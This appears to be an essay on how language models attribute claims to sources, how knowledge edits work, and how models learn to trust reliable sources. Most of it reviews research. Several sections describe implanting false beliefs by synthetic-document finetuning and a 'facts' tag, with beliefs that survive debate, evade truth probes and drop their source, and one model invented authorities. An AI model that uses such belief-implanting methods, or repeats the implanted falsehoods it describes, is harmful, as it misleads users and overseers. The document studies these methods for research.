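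A better test would use claims that can't be predicted from the type of source. Suppose the archive, which is usually right, has the wrong year for one bridge, and the unreliable blog has the right one. When asked what the archive claims, a model with a separate record of each source's claims would give the wrong year, while a model that has learned only that archives are usually right would give the correct one.

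*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can learn to separate true from false text without any authors in the data. Each training example makes two statements, for instance about the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both have randomly chosen answers. The examples contain no names and don't differ in style. When ρ is 0.5, a network that has memorised the facts but doesn't use the first statement can give the correct second answer a probability only slightly above 0.5. A network that also uses the first statement can raise that probability to nearly 1 when the first statement is correct. With many possible answers, this reduces the average prediction loss by about one bit per example. At ρ = 0.99 the reduction is only 0.08 bits.

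The networks first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, developed activations that let a linear classifier separate true examples from false ones. The networks needed only one bit of information about the current text, and there was no source to record. In this experiment, "true" means only "most frequent in training".

The argument requires false statements to occur together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in news articles whose events are labeled for factuality. The probability that two events from the same article were both "certainly false" was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if they were independent. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A correct report that a minister did not resign contains a "certainly false" event, so the clustering may have little to do with unreliable authors.

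### Documents with name tags

A model can name a source only if its training data includes a name for that source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) therefore gave every training document an identifier. They assembled 100,000 short documents from facts about fictional people. Each document covered two to four people, and its identifier combined the first letters of their surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents, then finetuned it to answer questions and cite a document. The finetuning questions covered half of the documents and the test questions covered the other half, so on the test the model had to rely on what it had learned from training on the documents themselves.

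How well the model could cite its training documents depended on where their identifiers were placed. It cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. It therefore got both right for about 42% of all questions, and for another 47% it gave the right answer but not the right source. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that an identifier at the end becomes attached to the document as a whole, while the model is tested on the source of a single fact. In support of this, a single identifier at the end worked reasonably well when the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

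The surnames helped the model, but they were not decisive. With random eight-digit identifiers instead, it still named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers.

Repetition affected facts and sources differently. Shuffling the sentences of a document and training on the shuffled copies as well improved citation. Copying a document's facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. Facts on the web usually spread in the second way, from page to page, which suggests that a model could become surer of a date without getting any better at naming where it came from. (Once a fact has several homes, though, failing to name the original one is a less serious error.)

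Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from synthetic biographies to Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, using titles as identifiers. Placing the title after the text achieved very little. On questions about scientific papers, 2.4% of the citations by a model with 7 billion parameters were correct. So they generated exercises in which the model either recalled what a named document contained or was given facts from several documents and had to cite their titles. This enlarged the training text about sevenfold and raised the share of correct citations to 32.6%.

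Another test used the invented documents, which no model could have seen before. The table shows the percentage of titles the model got right on its first guess, given different amounts of help.

| Training | Whole document | Part of the document | Question and correct answer | Question and model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title after the text | 27.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Title after the text, more repetitions | 74.6 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
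| Practice in both directions | 95.2 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 54.2 |

The model in the middle row gives the correct title three times out of four when shown the whole text, but almost never when shown a single fact from it. Testing only with full documents would hide this weakness, and testing only with questions would wrongly suggest that the model hasn't learned the titles.

Recalling what a source claims and naming the source of a claim are also partly separate skills. When a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, was trained only to recall a given document's facts, just 3.0% of its citations for the scientific questions were correct. This rose to 17.6% when it was trained only to name the document a given fact came from. Huang and colleagues scored answers and citations, but not the question that matters most for source-relative knowledge, "What does this document claim?"

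Ordinary pre-training includes no such practice. Huang and colleagues gave the scientific questions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with three examples of how to cite. It scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations matched the right paper. The comparison puts GPT-4.1 at a slight disadvantage because it had to write out a title unaided while the other models chose from a list, and the accuracy score is generous because GPT-4.1 also graded the answers. But the gap is very large. Wikipedia is an exception. On its questions, the 7-billion-parameter model got 20.0% of its citations right before it trained on any titles, probably because a Wikipedia title is usually the name of the thing the question is about.

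A model can also learn to use a source label without learning to produce it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, each document's web address preceded its text for the first 90% of training, but training scored only the model's predictions of the text. After training, the model correctly answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

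Invented addresses, such as one for a non-existent quiz site, also helped. The researchers chose one to suit each of ten tasks, and the average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while a model trained without addresses gained 0.1 points. The gain is small and comes from one training run per model. But a non-existent site has published nothing for a model to learn, so any help from its address must come from the kind of site the address suggests. The paper did not test whether the model could identify which site a claim came from.

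These labelling experiments show that a model can record sources and must be trained to use those records, but not that it keeps them separate when sources disagree. In Khalifa and colleagues' main experiments, each fact appeared in only one document, and Huang and colleagues tested citation of supporting documents, not contradictory ones. Joshi and colleagues' named agents did contradict one another, but their disagreements came from consistent ways of interpreting an operator, so a model could predict an agent's answers from its type without remembering its individual claims.

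### Two biographies of one person

*Where Knowledge Collides* examines contradictory claims without labels. Its training text included pairs of conflicting biographies for 1,000 invented people and single biographies for another 1,000. Four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters were trained on this text. When asked about the disputed attribute, such as the person's university, they gave the second biography's version for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people. This is the result expected from a blend weighted by frequency, since the two versions were equally common.

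However, the models still seem to store both versions. The experimenters identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) that contributed most to the answer the model had not given, and multiplied their output by five. This switched the answer to the other biography's version in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this success is to be expected, because they had chosen the heads for supporting that answer. For real-world facts with an invented alternative, the same intervention worked in only 48% to 78% of cases. The experimenters tentatively conclude that distinct circuits hold the competing facts, and that the prompt determines which circuit produces the answer.

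So a model can store two conflicting claims without their sources and still answer as if it had blended them. Counting its answers would not show whether it had stored a blend or separate claims. Because the biographies did not come from named authors, the experiment shows that contradictory claims can coexist without source labels, but not that a model drops labels it once had. With real pages, a model might retain some of the context, such as the blog's chatty tone, and answer 1911 when a prompt has the same tone. This would be a partial record of the source, tied to its style rather than its name.

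Style also seems to affect how much weight each source gets in a blend. *Where Knowledge Collides* reports that an earlier paper, *Formality is Favored* (2024), found that models develop a bias towards formal, well-written text with fewer spelling mistakes. If the archive and the blog each had one page about the bridge, such a model would lean towards the archive's date, 1904, before learning anything about either source's accuracy. A preference for that date therefore doesn't show that the model has kept a record of the archive as its source.

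### Sources that go missing in the answer

A model that leaves out a source may still have retained it from training. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that when models answered questions about documents supplied with the question, they often restated attributed claims as plain fact. For example, they presented concerns that a news article had quoted from a source as their own assertions. A model could treat its training text the same way, stating that the bridge opened in 1911 without mentioning that the claim came from a blog, even if it could have said so when asked.

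Asking a model about its sources is an imperfect remedy, because its report might itself be a guess. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), models read a one-sentence document that was true, false or irrelevant, then answered a simple factual question, such as what the capital of France is. They then reported whether the answer had come from the document or from memory. The experimenters swapped stored activations between runs that had read different documents, and showed that the report depends on a trace left by the process of answering, not just on whether the document is still there to consult. The trace might record that the document was used or only that it was available. The report also distinguishes only the prompt from the model's memory, so it could not tell the archive from the blog, which would both count as memory.

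## What does an edit change when it names no source?

A developer who wants a model to date the bridge to 1911 can train it to complete "The bridge opened in" with "1911". The request contains a prompt and an answer, but nothing about who claims the new date or on what evidence. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context. People depend on context when they revise their beliefs. Whether someone should accept that "half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck" depends partly on what the speakers have already agreed the phrase means, and a single prompt and answer can't convey that.

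Without a source, it is also unclear whether the model should accept the edit. Hase and colleagues point out that developers want to be able to change any belief in a model, however firmly it is held. But they also want the model to resist false claims from untrustworthy people, such as a user who insists on something untrue or an attacker who finetunes the model to remove its safeguards. Tests of editing methods don't distinguish these situations. A model that kept answering 1904 would fail such a test even if the request came from the blog's author.

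It is also doubtful that this kind of training counts as telling the model anything. A standard edit is a short run of ordinary next-word training, often no more than 20 to 40 steps. The texts used in pre-training and the human ratings used in post-training don't change while the model learns from them. Hase and colleagues argue that models therefore get no practice at revising a belief in response to new information. A few more training steps may raise the probability of "1911" without the model doing anything that resembles revising a belief.

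### Four ways to reach 0.90

In the mixture for the bridge, the archive has weight 0.6 and the blog 0.4, and each gives its own date with probability 0.95, so the model answers the plain question with 1911 with probability 0.41. Suppose the developer wants to raise that probability to 0.90.

The edit could lower the archive's weight, w, so that the model treats the plain question as more likely to come from the blog:

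w × 0.05 + (1 − w) × 0.95 = 0.90, so w ≈ 0.06

It could instead leave the weights alone and change what the model expects the archive to write. If a is the probability that the archive gives 1911, then

0.6 × a + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.90, so a ≈ 0.87

The edit could instead make both sources give 1911 with probability 0.90. Changing the blog's probability alone would not be enough, because even if the blog were certain to give 1911, the total probability of 1911 would only reach 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43.

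If a model has a default view of its own, the edit could instead move that view to 0.90 and leave its memory of both sources unchanged.

The plain question gets the answer 1911 with probability 0.90 in all four cases. The table shows the probability of 1911 when the question is asked in other ways. The last column gives the probability of the archive's date for a second bridge, on which the archive and the blog disagree in the same way. That probability was 0.59 before the edit.

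| What the edit changed | "According to the archive" | "According to the blog" | Plain question after an archive-like sentence | Archive's date for the second bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archive's weight | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| What the archive claims | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| What both sources claim | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The default view only | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

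Asking the model what the archive says shows whether the edit changed the archive's claim. It can't show whether the edit lowered the archive's weight or gave the model a new default view, because the weight doesn't matter once the question names the archive. A question about the second bridge can tell these apart, because if the edit lowered the archive's weight, the model will also give the blog's date for that bridge, although nobody asked for this change.

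These figures assume that the archive has the same weight for every subject. A real model might weight it differently for bridges and baptisms, which would keep the damage closer to the edited fact. A real edit could also do a little of all four things.

### Which answers should change?

The right outcome depends on why the developer is making the edit. The table gives three possible reasons. In each case, the model initially believes 1904, and attributes 1904 to the archive and 1911 to the blog.

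| Reason for the edit | "When did it open?" | "What does the archive say?" | "What does the blog say?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error: the contractor's records show that the bridge opened in 1911 | 1911 | 1904 | 1911 |
| Recording a new event: a replacement bridge opened in 2026 | 2026 for the new bridge, 1904 for the old one | 1904, until the archive updates its page | 1911, until the blog updates its page |
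| Correcting an attribution: the archive's page has always given 1911 | Probably 1911, since the two sources agree | 1911 | 1911 |

An edit meant to correct an error should change the model's default view and leave both reports intact. If it also made the model attribute 1911 to the archive, it would replace one false belief with another. When the developer is correcting an attribution, however, the edit should change what the model attributes to the archive. The model's own answer should then change only to the extent that it relied on the archive. In the mixture, 1911 would rise to 0.95. But a model that had also learned of a dated photograph of the opening might reasonably keep 1904 and conclude that both sources are wrong.

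Researchers have paid little attention to correcting real errors. Hase and colleagues observe that almost every evaluation turns a true answer into a false one, and they cite earlier work in which implanting falsehoods proved easier than correcting mistakes. False edits also make it harder to say what sources should claim. If an edit places the Space Needle in London, for example, it is unclear whether Seattle's tourist office would still advertise it. Hase and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the edit "Obama and Trudeau are compatriots", which gives no reason to choose between the possibilities that both men might be American or both Canadian.

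### An ideal reasoner for comparison

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate how a model should respond to an edit. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and generated short sentences about them, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". The corpus contains 204 million tokens and 100,000 true facts. They added noise, so the corpus sometimes gives a wrong value for a fact, but the right value is always the most frequent.

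Some facts in this world depend on others. Where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. Similar links connect an athlete's position to a team, a sport to a time zone, and an entity's type to its country. These links are probabilistic, so a graduate of an architecture school is likely to be an architect but may not be.

The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model that counts sentences. It gives every possible answer a starting count of one and adds one for each sentence that states it:

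P(answer) = (1 + sentences giving that answer) / (possible answers + total sentences)

Suppose six sentences date the bridge to 1904, four date it to 1911, and no other year is possible. The probability of 1911 is 5/12, or about 0.42. An edit counts as extra sentences, and 58 more for 1911 would raise the probability to 63/70, or 0.90. In the actual test, an edit counted either as 1,000 sentences or as the smallest number that would raise the new answer's probability to 0.95, which for the bridge would be 128.

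For facts that depend on others, the reasoner averages over the possibilities:

P(occupation | person) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

This has the same form as the mixture formula, with schools in place of sources. If an edit changes the person's school, the formula gives the exact probability each occupation should then have.

Hase and colleagues trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on the corpus until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts. They then edited it by finetuning a small part of the network and compared its answers with the ideal reasoner's on 5,000 test cases. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make this change.

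This failure was typical. The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the ideal reasoner's, and error is the average distance between the model's probabilities and the ideal reasoner's.

| Question | Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | Accuracy | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The edited fact | Error | 0.20 | 0.04 |
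| A dependent fact about the same subject | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | Error | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The right answers had changed, and the model seems to have kept giving the old ones, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.01 doesn't mean that it forgot people's occupations. Across all edits, including those that should have left the dependent answer unchanged, accuracy on dependent facts fell from 0.93 to 0.76.

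The edited models also failed to raise the probability of sentences stating that the new claim "is true", but this is weaker evidence because the network had not learned what "true", "and" and "not" mean even before the edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network might do better. They add that other Bayesian models could reasonably serve as the standard, and that they specified in theirs which facts depend on which.

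Neither the corpus nor the edits name a source, so the ideal reasoner can't tell 58 independent witnesses from one blog post copied 58 times. Its 0.42 is both the probability that the bridge opened in 1911 and a forecast of what the next sentence about the bridge will say. Without sources, it has no way to separate the two.

If each sentence named its source, the reasoner could keep a separate count for each source. If the six sentences for 1904 came from the archive and the four for 1911 came from the blog, adding 58 sentences under the blog's name would raise the blog's probability of 1911 to 63/64, about 0.98, and leave the archive's probability of 1904 at 7/8, about 0.88. The reasoner could answer the plain question by adding a variable for the year the bridge really opened and an error rate for each source. Each kind of edit in the earlier table would then have a numerical target for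 all three questions, and an experimenter could measure how far a language model fell short on each.

### How deep does an implanted belief go?

Slocum and colleagues tested edits on a full-sized chatbot, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training, and measure it by generality, robustness and internal representation. They used 24 false claims of differing plausibility, and compared three methods:

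- Prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective.
- AlphaEdit. This method alters selected parameters to replace the link between a subject and one object with a link to another, for instance between the best temperature for baking a cake and 450°F instead of 350°F.
- Synthetic document finetuning, with 40,000 documents for each claim.

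Each claim came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. These paragraphs supply some of the missing context. A model that learns from them that gravity follows an inverse cube law can also learn whether the year still has 365 days. But they leave out which real sources accept the claim and which deny it.

The generality tests required the model to use a claim without being asked about it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Prompting and synthetic documents passed, except on the least plausible claims, but AlphaEdit mostly failed.

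This looks far better than the 1% in the smaller Bayesian test, but the comparison is unfair because that test's edits trained the network on only one sentence. The synthetic documents spell out many of a claim's consequences, so a model can repeat some of them without inferring them. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them less varied, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but performance on the generality tests got much worse.

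Models prompted with a false claim and models finetuned on synthetic documents behaved differently in the robustness tests. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, had it look for mistakes in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. One claim was that Kansas voters passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections. In fact, they rejected it. In the published debates, the model finetuned on documents defended the false result to the end, citing rural turnout, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic". Even when a finetuned Qwen model reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions, it changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases.

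To examine the model's internal representations, the researchers first used an ordinary truth probe. With both prompting and synthetic documents, the probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. But the prompted model dropped its claims under pressure, so this probe result is poor evidence that a model believes a claim.

They therefore designed a stricter test on a smaller Llama model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the last. The implanted true claims stop the probe from succeeding merely by recognising synthetic training. The table summarises the results for synthetic documents.

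| Type of claim | Example | Withstands criticism and debate | Escapes the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | All claims |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | 3 of 5 claims |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | No |
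| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | No |

Edits tended to succeed more when the false claim was already plausible to the unedited model. The probability that model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question accounted for about 60% of the variation in most of the later scores. Less plausible claims also needed more text. For one egregious claim, replacing the 40,000 documents with repeated passes over 2,000 reduced the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

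Slocum and colleagues write that the method "often (but not always) implants genuine beliefs". The gravity claim shows why the qualification is needed. The finetuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On the simulator view, the edit changed the speaker the model simulates when solving problems but not the one it simulates when looking for mistakes. The model may instead have had a single weak belief that the request for mistakes was enough to overturn.

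### Whom do the synthetic documents quote?

Synthetic document finetuning comes closest to the edit that changes what both sources claim, because its documents imitate many kinds of source and all support the same claim. In the bridge example, some of these documents would probably imitate county records. Training a model to predict "1911" in such records could change the date it attributes to the archive, which would be wrong if the purpose was to correct the archive's error.

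Slocum and colleagues also tried finetuning on invented conversations instead of documents. In one conversation they published, the assistant insists on baking cakes at 450°F and recommends several references, including a real textbook, *Professional Baking* by Wayne Gisslen. The training was meant to change what the model believes about oven temperature, but text like this also misrepresents what the textbook supports. The researchers measured the model's belief in the temperature but did not test what it would then say about Gisslen.

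In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues varied the people and institutions cited in the documents. One version cited well-known, credible ones, another cited plausible invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. These changes didn't affect how strongly the models adopted the claims, although replacing technical language with plain language weakened belief on some tests. Even disclaimers stating that the documents were false had little effect on belief in the more plausible claims. The researchers measured only belief, so the results don't show whether the models learned to attribute the claims to the people cited.

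### A tag that the model believes

An edit can also make a model accept claims from one place. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trains a single model to believe whatever appears in a "facts" tag in its system prompt. Each training document follows a tag containing the claim it supports, and training computes the loss only on the document. The experimenters test the model by putting a new false claim in the tag and then using it as an ordinary chatbot.

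An answer counts as belief only if the model acts on the claim and never mentions the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. By this measure, the original model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, believed the claims 9% of the time on simple questions. The rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model sometimes invented authorities for a claim and dismissed the true account as outdated.

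*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* counts an answer as a failure if it attributes the tagged claim to the prompt. In a smaller test, the original model acted on the claim in 30% of its answers, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. In most of the others, it presumably wrote something like "the provided facts say that the bridge opened in 1911", which is an accurate report of a source. The scoring rule suits the paper's purpose of studying how models behave when they hold false beliefs, but it also means that the training teaches the model to drop a correct attribution.

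In a second stage, the experimenters rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning its source. They acknowledge that this may have taught the model not to mention the tag without strengthening its belief in the claim. So they examined its activations with a "Jacobian lens", which estimates the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce. When a false claim was in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the original model but hardly at all in the trained one. This suggests that the trained model was not rejecting the claim internally, though a model that had stopped checking tagged claims might show the same pattern.

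When a user twice told the model that authoritative sources contradicted the tagged claim, it gave up the claim more often than models finetuned on documents about that claim alone. It also did worse on events after its training data ended. With no earlier knowledge of these events, it tended to attribute the claim to the prompt.

### Damage to other beliefs

Training a model on a false claim can make it bring up the claim in unrelated answers, as Slocum and colleagues found when they took no precautions. A model trained on false claims about the ALS drug Relyvrio gave the drug as an example when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this problem. So did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model did not have to predict, which tied the material to the marker.

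Training a model on false claims also seems to blur the distinction between truth and falsehood more generally. Before finetuning, a probe on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave simple true statements an average probability of 0.90 of being true, and simple false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After finetuning on synthetic documents for one of three egregiously false claims, the gap was 0.78, 0.73 or 0.67, depending on the claim. Refitting the probe to the finetuned model did not remove the effect. Finetuning on airline booking conversations left the gap at 0.88.

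Falsehood may not be the only cause, however. Finetuning on worked mathematics problems, which are not false, reduced the gap to 0.75. Any large change of subject matter may cause part of the loss, though the test used only 40 statements.

The implanted beliefs also did not always spread to claims that would be more likely if those beliefs were true. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of false baking instructions rose by 0.38, while the average probability of 20 related claims fell by 0.02. A model can therefore become worse at telling truth from falsehood without forming a coherent set of false beliefs.

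The facts tag seems to do less damage. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. Finetuning on a single false claim narrowed the gap between the two averages, but the model trained with tags kept most of it, probably because it had learned to accept false claims only when the tag was present. The experimenters had chosen the training settings to achieve this, and had included true claims in some tags so that the tag itself would not signal falsehood. The tag thus works somewhat like a source whose claims stay separate from the model's other knowledge, except that the model no longer names the source.

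### Do these tests ask what sources claim?

None of these tests includes questions about what each of two conflicting sources claims, so an edited model could pass all of them whether or not the edit falsified its record of the archive.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, comes closer by attaching a source to the edit. The method adds a separate network that adjusts the parameter changes made during finetuning. Penman trains this network using a copy of the language model as a teacher, with a prompt that states where the documents come from. The network learns to adjust finetuning so that the finetuned model, without that prompt, answers as the teacher would. Once trained, the network also works on documents it was not trained on.

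One version presents the documents as part of a safety evaluation by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Models finetuned with it attributed invented content to that source and resisted the planted claims in 90% to 99% of answers across four test sets. Models given ordinary finetuning on the same kinds of documents resisted the claims in 1% to 30% of answers. An edit can therefore include an attribution. But each new source needs its own network, which takes about 190 hours of computing on high-end processors, so the archive and the blog would need one each.

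A Redwood evaluation is also an easy source to handle, because the attribution is a reason to doubt the claim. The contractor's records are harder, because the model should attribute 1911 to them and believe it, but still report that the archive gives the date as 1904. To test this, an experimenter could finetune a model on named documents that disagree, edit its answer about one bridge, and then ask it about each document and about a second bridge that the edit didn't mention.

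## How should a source's claims change trust in it, and do models learn this?

Suppose a local newspaper has a column that answers readers' yes-or-no questions about history. The column has a 0.8 probability of being reliable, meaning that 95% of its answers are right. Otherwise, half of its answers are right. A reader asks whether a local bridge once stood over a different river. Bridges seldom move, so we give this a probability of 0.01 before reading the answer. The column's answer is yes.

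That answer is evidence about the column as well as the bridge. A reliable column would say yes either because the bridge did move or because of one of its rare mistakes:

P(yes | reliable) = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059

An unreliable column would say yes with probability 0.5. The overall probability of a yes is therefore 0.8 × 0.059 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.147, and Bayes' rule gives

P(reliable | yes) = 0.8 × 0.059 / 0.147 ≈ 0.32

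P(moved | yes) = 0.01 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.147 ≈ 0.06

Trust in the column falls from 0.80 to 0.32, while credence in the claim rises only from 0.01 to 0.06. Trust falls this far because an unreliable column is more than eight times as likely as a reliable one to say yes to this question. The lower trust also affects how much we should believe the column's other answers. If it next says yes to a claim with even odds, our credence in that claim should rise to 0.64, whereas it would have risen to 0.86 at the original level of trust.

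The effect on trust depends on how surprising the claim is:

| Probability of the claim beforehand | Credence in the claim after a yes | Trust in the column after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

However, a claim with a low prior doesn't always reduce trust in its source. Suppose the bridge is equally likely to have opened in any of 100 years, and the column, when wrong, gives one of the other 99 at random. Each year has a prior of 0.01, but if the column gives 1911, trust stays at 0.80 and credence in 1911 rises to 0.86. Trust doesn't change because the column had to give some year, and a reliable column is as likely as an unreliable one to give 1911. Trust should fall only when reliable sources are less likely than unreliable ones to make the claim.

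### When may an edit override the calculation?

A developer could finetune a model on the claim that the bridge moved, stopping when the model's credence in the claim reached 0.99. If the developer's only evidence is the column, this training is a mistake, because the evidence supports a credence of 0.06. A standard test of editing would still count it as a success.

If the developer has found the contractor's records of the move, the edit is justified, because the developer is applying Bayes' rule with evidence the model lacked. But 0.99 may still be too high. Suppose the developer's finding is independent of the column and has a 1% chance of being wrong, whichever answer is true. Combining it with the column's yes raises the credence from 0.06 to 0.86.

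An edit of this kind should also change the model's trust in the column. If the bridge moved, the column was right about something unlikely, and trust in it should be 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.86 ≈ 0.88. If the bridge didn't move, trust should be about 0.29. An edit that installs the claim but leaves trust at 0.32 gives the model inconsistent beliefs.

This is a risk when the installed claim is false, as it usually is in editing research. A model that keeps its beliefs coherent would raise its trust in the column to 0.88, when the right figure is 0.29, and would then accept more of the column's other answers. The error would spread further in models that are better at working out the consequences of an edit.

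### Tags with a track record

To behave like the ideal reader, a model would have to learn during training which sources are usually right, and then learn more from their later claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) believe their paper *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* is the first to demonstrate clearly that ordinary training can produce this behavior.

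They used six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, on topics such as nationality and occupation. In most of the questions they replaced the name with a random alias, so "What did Cleopatra do?" became "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples, called definitions, linked aliases to names. Each consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings that stood for sources.

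Finetuning had two stages. In the first, the model trained on questions and answers about aliases, along with definitions of those aliases that each carried one of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, so the tag was the only clue to which definitions to believe.

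The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, more often gave the answer a definition implied when that definition had the reliable tag. The paper calls the differences "small but significant" and shows their size only in graphs. The differences held up over 20 runs, each with fresh tags, aliases and groupings, so an accidental meaning of a particular string can't explain them.

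The training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict the text of both about equally well, but it used one kind more when answering questions. In this small setting, how well the model learned a source's claims did not determine how far it accepted them.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how informative the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whichever definitions matched the answers. The more the tags differed in accuracy, the more the model favored the reliable one. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model relied more on the reliable tag's wrong definitions than on the unreliable tag's correct ones. This is too much trust by the Bayesian standard, because training included five answers about each alias, and five answers that are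 all false of Cleopatra should outweigh a tag that is right 95% of the time.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. But larger models also know more about famous people. A model that doesn't know whether Socrates lived in the UK can't tell that a definition contradicts an answer, so the trend may reflect better factual knowledge rather than a better ability to learn about sources. The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models. They claim to have reproduced it in T5, which has a different design, but they are less certain in their appendix, where they report no apparent effect in one two-stage test.

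When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, a kind of question absent from training, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger than before. But the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never encountered than on those with the reliable tag. This is hard to reconcile with learned trust, because an ideal reader would trust a source with a perfect record more than an unknown one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the unfamiliar tag's advantage, which disappeared when they merged the two stages into one. For direct questions, the two-stage experiment therefore shows that a bad record reduced uptake, but not that a good record increased it.

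### Why would a tag affect learning?

Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the difference must come from the model's state after the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two mechanisms, which could both contribute.

Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and this push is called its gradient. Training on small batches tends to favour parameter settings where the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. According to the gradient alignment hypothesis, the first stage may have brought the model to a point where learning a definition with the reliable tag also pushes it towards the matching answers. Before the second stage, the researchers compared the gradients of the new definitions with those of the questions about them, and found that their directions were more similar for the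 reliable tag. The distance between the gradients was no smaller for the reliable tag and possibly larger, which the researchers attribute to that tag's gradients being larger.

Larger batches should weaken this tendency. The effect did shrink as batches grew, and it almost vanished when the whole dataset formed one batch. But performance on everything else also got worse, so the result is inconclusive.

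Under the selective retrieval hypothesis, the model stores definitions in slightly different ways depending on their tags and learns to look up only the reliable ones. If it checked the tag whenever it answered, its activations at that moment should contain the tag, but a linear probe couldn't find it there. The same kind of probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions, so the method can work. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the model probably doesn't work out a definition's tag when it answers a question, although it may still have learned to retrieve only from where the reliable definitions are stored.

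If they are right, a source can affect how much a model learns from a text without the model keeping a readable record of the source. This effect is separate from the truthful personas that Joshi and colleagues proposed, which affect what a model writes once it has inferred the type of speaker.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it helpful to interpret the model as having learned that one tag means "this is true" and the other "this is false", but they doubt that this interpretation would have predicted their results. In a further test, they replaced the tags with the words "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. Questions about names showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements better, but questions about facts such as the person's country did not. If plain English negation has such an uneven effect, knowing what a tag means can't fully explain how it affects learning.

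### TechNews against BusinessNews

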